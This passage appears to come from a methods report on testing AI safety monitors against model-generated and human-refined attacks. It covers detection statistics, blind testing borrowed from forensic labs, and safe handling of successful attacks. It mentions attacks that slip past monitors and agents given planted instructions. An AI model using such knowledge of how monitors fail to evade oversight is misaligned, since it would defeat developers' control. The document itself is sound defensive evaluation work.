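A monitor's detection rate depends on how difficult the attacks are. If two monitors both catch every test attack, the developer learns little about which is better. The test should therefore include attacks that range from crude to expert, and the developer should report a detection rate for each level.

Some cases in a monitor test are inconclusive. A model reviewer may refuse to score a case or pass it to a person, and a grader may be unable to tell whether an attack would have caused harm. Developers should decide before the test how to count these cases, and publish the totals so that readers can recalculate the results under a different rule.

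Houston's experience also supports testing the whole process, since a flag does no good if the reviewer dismisses it. Developers can place simulated attacks among real alerts, without telling the reviewers which are which, and count how many the reviewers confirm. They should measure the combined result directly instead of multiplying the miss rates of the monitor and the reviewers. If examiners' errors in the 2011 fingerprint study had been independent, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded about 0.56% of matching pairs (7.5% of 7.5%). Ulery and colleagues estimated 0.85%, because some pairs misled many examiners.

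Tests of a classifier also need to be disguised. A classifier can't try harder when it is being tested, but it can react to features that appear only in test material, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files. Like Houston's neat handwriting, these features could make the measured detection rate too high. One check is to train a simple program to separate harmless test records from harmless real ones. If it succeeds easily, the test material contains giveaways that the monitor might also be using.

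PCAST wanted laboratories to test each examiner because examiners differ from one another. Copies of a monitor are identical, so one test covers them all until the developer changes something, but the attackers in a monitor test do differ from one another.

Attackers also adapt, whereas the volunteers who left fingerprints for these studies had no reason to. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular attack budget at a particular time, so developers should report the budget with the rate and repeat the test.

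### Two monitors and two kinds of attack

The basic experiment uses two copies of the same monitor. The developer tunes the machine-only monitor entirely on model-generated attacks. For the mixed monitor, human-refined attacks replace some of the model-generated ones, so the total stays the same. The developer then sets each monitor's threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless cases, and tests both monitors on fresh attacks of both kinds. With invented results, the four detection rates might be:

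| Monitor | Model-generated attacks | Human-refined attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-only | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Mixed | 88% | 80% | 8 points |

Changing the tuning set shrinks the gap from 30 points to 8. Of that 22-point reduction, 20 points come from the mixed monitor doing better on human-refined attacks, and 2 come from it doing slightly worse on model-generated ones. A developer deciding whether to pay for human-refined attacks should look at the 20-point improvement and the 2-point decline separately, because the gap also shrinks when a monitor gets worse at catching model-generated attacks.

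The remaining 8 points of the gap may exist because these attacks are difficult for any monitor, or because the tuning set contained too few human-refined examples. To find out, the developer could tune more monitors on sets in which 10%, 25% and 50% of the attacks are human-refined. If the gap stops shrinking as the share rises, more examples of the same kind probably won't help.

Differences in percentage points can be misleading near 100%, where detection rates have little room to rise. We can check for this by converting the rates into distances between bell curves, as in the invented example that introduced thresholds. On that scale, the gap between the two kinds of attack falls from 1.03 standard deviations to 0.33, a reduction of 68%. This is close to the 73% reduction in percentage points, so the conclusion does not depend much on the scale.

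The mixed monitor might also improve simply because its tuning set is more varied. To test this, the developer could tune a third monitor, replacing the same number of model-generated attacks with drafts revised by a language model that was given the same instructions as the human editors. If this monitor also caught about 80% of human-refined attacks, the benefit would not depend on people, and the developer could get it more cheaply.

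The monitors should start from the same model and go through the same training. Because training is partly random, the developer should train several copies of each monitor and report how much they vary. Otherwise, a difference of 2 points might be due to chance. For a model reviewer with no tuning set, the experiment reduces to one row of the table.

The false positive rates must also actually be equal, and checking this takes many harmless cases. If a threshold produces 100 false alarms on 10,000 harmless cases, the measured rate is 1% and the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. If the target is 0.1%, the same set produces only 10 false alarms, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. That range is much wider relative to the target, so strict thresholds need much larger sets.

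### Controls for a fair comparison

Human-refined attacks may differ from model-generated ones in topic, length or the model that wrote the first draft. The best way to remove these differences is to test the same attack before and after refinement. The developer should assign drafts to editors at random, because people who choose their own drafts may pick the most promising ones. Selection is also part of how people refine attacks, so the developer should test it separately. Editors could choose the best of ten drafts without changing it, and the developer could compare their choices with random choices and a language model's.

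Giving editors feedback can bias the comparison between monitors. If editors revise their attacks until the machine-only monitor misses them, the same attacks will probably do worse against the mixed monitor, which the editors never saw. The mixed monitor would then look better even if tuning had not improved it. Withholding both monitors' scores from editors makes the comparison fair, but it represents a weak attacker. A stronger test randomly assigns each editor to attack one of the two monitors live, without telling them which.

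To also test whether people and AI attack better together than alone, the developer should compare people, AI, and the two working as a team. Each group should have the same targets, information and feedback, and the same amount of money to spend on labour and computing. The developer can then report the share of targets each group beats, along with the time to failure or cost per failure. Collaboration helps only if the team beats both other groups, as well as separate human and AI attempts with the same total cost.

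Nobody who writes attacks for the tuning set should write any for the test set. Otherwise, the monitor may score well by recognising a few people's habits, as researchers suspected the injury classifier did. The developer should also keep all versions of an attack in the same set, since an edited version may still share most of its words with the original. Ideally, an outside body would hold the final test set, as NIST does with its morphs.

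A monitor tuned on human-refined attacks might learn to flag any text that a person has edited. To prevent this, the same editors should also revise harmless drafts, some for the tuning set and others for the test. Suppose the mixed monitor flags 1% of all harmless cases but 10% of those that people have edited. Its 80% detection rate would then come partly from flagging edited text in general, and most of its false alarms would affect people who polish their own AI drafts.

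Refinement can also make an attack harmless, because an editor who removes everything suspicious may remove the dangerous part too. Letting such an attack through is correct. Suppose the machine-only monitor misses 160 of 400 refined attacks, but 40 of the missed attacks would no longer do any harm. Its detection rate on the attacks that still work is 240 out of 360, or 67% instead of 60%. If every original attack would have worked, the gap falls from 30 points to 23 without any change in tuning.

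Someone must check that each attack, original or refined, would do the intended harm. The graders should not know which version they are reading or what score the monitor gave it. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of firearms casework in which the odds that two examiners disagreed were five times as high when the second did not know the first's conclusion. If the graders use a language model to help, they should measure its accuracy separately for each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues give this advice for comparing jailbreak methods, because some methods produce confused answers that automated graders mistake for successes.

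### How many attacks, and by how many people

A monitor that catches every attack in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If the miss rate is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of no misses in n attacks is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10 attacks, the exact bound is 26%. PCAST uses the same reasoning to warn that a method with no errors in 100 independent tests could still have an error rate of 3%.

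With 400 attacks and no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.75%, but only if the attacks are independent. Attacks by one person tend to succeed or fail together because they share that person's skill and habits. Forensic examiners' errors cluster in the same way. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) studied 8,640 comparisons by 173 volunteer examiners and found that a limited number of them made most of the errors. They calculated their margins of error with a model that lets the error rate differ between examiners.

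A simpler method is to replace the number of attacks, n, with an effective sample size of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of attacks each person writes and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's attacks. ρ is 0 if one person's attacks are as independent as attacks by different people, and 1 if they all have the same result. If 20 people write 400 attacks in total and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The effective sample size is then about 83, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.75% to 3.6%.

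Recruiting more people is much more effective than asking the same people for more attacks:

| People | Attacks each | Total attacks | Effective sample at ρ = 0.2 | Upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.75% |

However many attacks 20 people write, the effective sample can never exceed 20/0.2, or 100. The bound therefore can't fall below about 3%.

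These figures are approximate. A beta-binomial model, the type Monson and colleagues used, gives a bound of about 2% for 20 people with 20 attacks each and the same correlation. If the monitor misses nothing, the developer also has to guess the correlation, because there are no misses from which to measure clustering. An estimate from an earlier test with similar attackers would be better than assuming independence, and the developer should show how the bound changes with other correlations.

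Clustering also makes the comparison between the two monitors less precise. With 400 independent attacks of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the invented 22-point effect runs from about 14 to 30 points. If 20 people wrote all the human-refined attacks and ρ is again 0.2, the interval widens to about 8 to 36 points. Both calculations treat the four detection rates as independent, but both monitors score the same attacks, so some of the chance variation should cancel out.

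Attack results cluster by person, and they may also cluster by starting draft, source model or harmful goal. The face-matching test by Phillips and colleagues was limited by its 20 image pairs, not by the number of examiners. A monitor test similarly needs many drafts and goals as well as many people.

### Official guidance on safeguard evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published official guidance on a closely related task, evaluating safeguards against misuse. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that form a step-by-step plan, with a template that developers can fill in. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, AISI says it hopes clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks will drive progress, as they have elsewhere in machine learning.

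AISI's plan is for judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, while the experiment with two monitors is for finding out why a particular monitor fails. Knowing how much tuning contributed to the monitor's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that the safeguards are adequate. But the experiment's results would be useful as one piece of evidence in an assessment under AISI's plan, especially if the developer had tuned and tested its monitor only on model-generated attacks.

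AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to use the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In such an argument, "the monitor caught 90% of attacks" is a weak premise if the attacks came only from a language model and the expected attackers are people with AI assistants. The detection rate for human-refined attacks, reported with its margin of error and the attackers' budget, would be much more relevant.

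AISI's guidance covers misuse safeguards, which it defines as technical measures to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. A monitor that looks for unauthorised actions by a company's own AI agents serves a different purpose, but the same experiment can still test it. The developer first has to decide who the human attacker would be, such as an outsider who plants instructions for the agent or a red teamer who imitates a misbehaving model.

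Several of PCAST's criteria for forensic studies apply directly to testing monitors. Researchers should fix the design and analysis in advance, use samples that represent real cases, and keep the correct answers from everyone who deals with the examiner. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should repeat it. A developer that writes the attacks, tunes the monitor and grades the results by itself does not meet these criteria.

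### Cost and safe handling

Blind testing in Houston takes a lot of staff time but few materials. In 2018, supplies for the blind fingerprint tests cost $20, while the laboratory spent $6,060 on commercial fingerprint tests. But Hundl and colleagues estimate that a laboratory-wide blind testing programme needs at least two full-time staff. Houston aimed to make blind cases about 5% of each section's monthly work. For a chatbot, 5% of traffic would be far too many attacks, so developers should choose the number according to the precision they need.

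People's time would also be most of the cost of testing a monitor. The experts in *Render Before Reading* cost about $139 an hour. At that rate, 400 attacks that take half an hour each would cost about $28,000. A fuller experiment might need 400 refined attacks for tuning, 400 for testing and 400 that people write without AI, which would cost about $83,000. Grading, computing and live attacks against each monitor would add to that. The $83,000 is about a fifth of what METR spent on AI models to investigate one hack.

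A developer with less money could begin by using the machine-only monitor to score one set of drafts before and after refinement. If the gap and its margin of error are both small after the harm check, there may be little reason to build the mixed monitor. To save money, the developer should reduce the number of attacks per person rather than the number of people.

Successful attacks are dangerous to keep because they show how to get past a working monitor. Testers can reduce the risk by using a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject, as the researchers did with fictional injuries. A stand-in lets ordinary contractors take part and works well for studying the effect of tuning, but it can't show how often the monitor detects requests about real weapons. To measure that, a small group of vetted experts should work on an isolated system, with access only to the material they need.

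Test cases must also stay out of the systems that handle real ones. Houston registers volunteers' fingerprints under false names in a local database, and its procedures keep test prints and DNA profiles out of national databases. AI developers need similar barriers so that test attacks don't enter other models' training data, distort statistics on real misuse or get innocent accounts banned. Simulated attacks in a live alert queue should carry a hidden label, so that the test team can stop any response before it affects a real user.

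Secrecy conflicts with PCAST's recommendations that laboratories release test problems after use and that researchers share their data. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the UK institute planned to publish only selected results and to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. For attacks on monitors, a reasonable compromise is to publish the design, the attack budgets, the scoring rules and the totals in every category, and to let independent auditors inspect the attacks under supervision. Developers can give each attacker a code, as Ulery and colleagues did with their examiners, so that outsiders can check how far the misses cluster by person without learning anyone's name.
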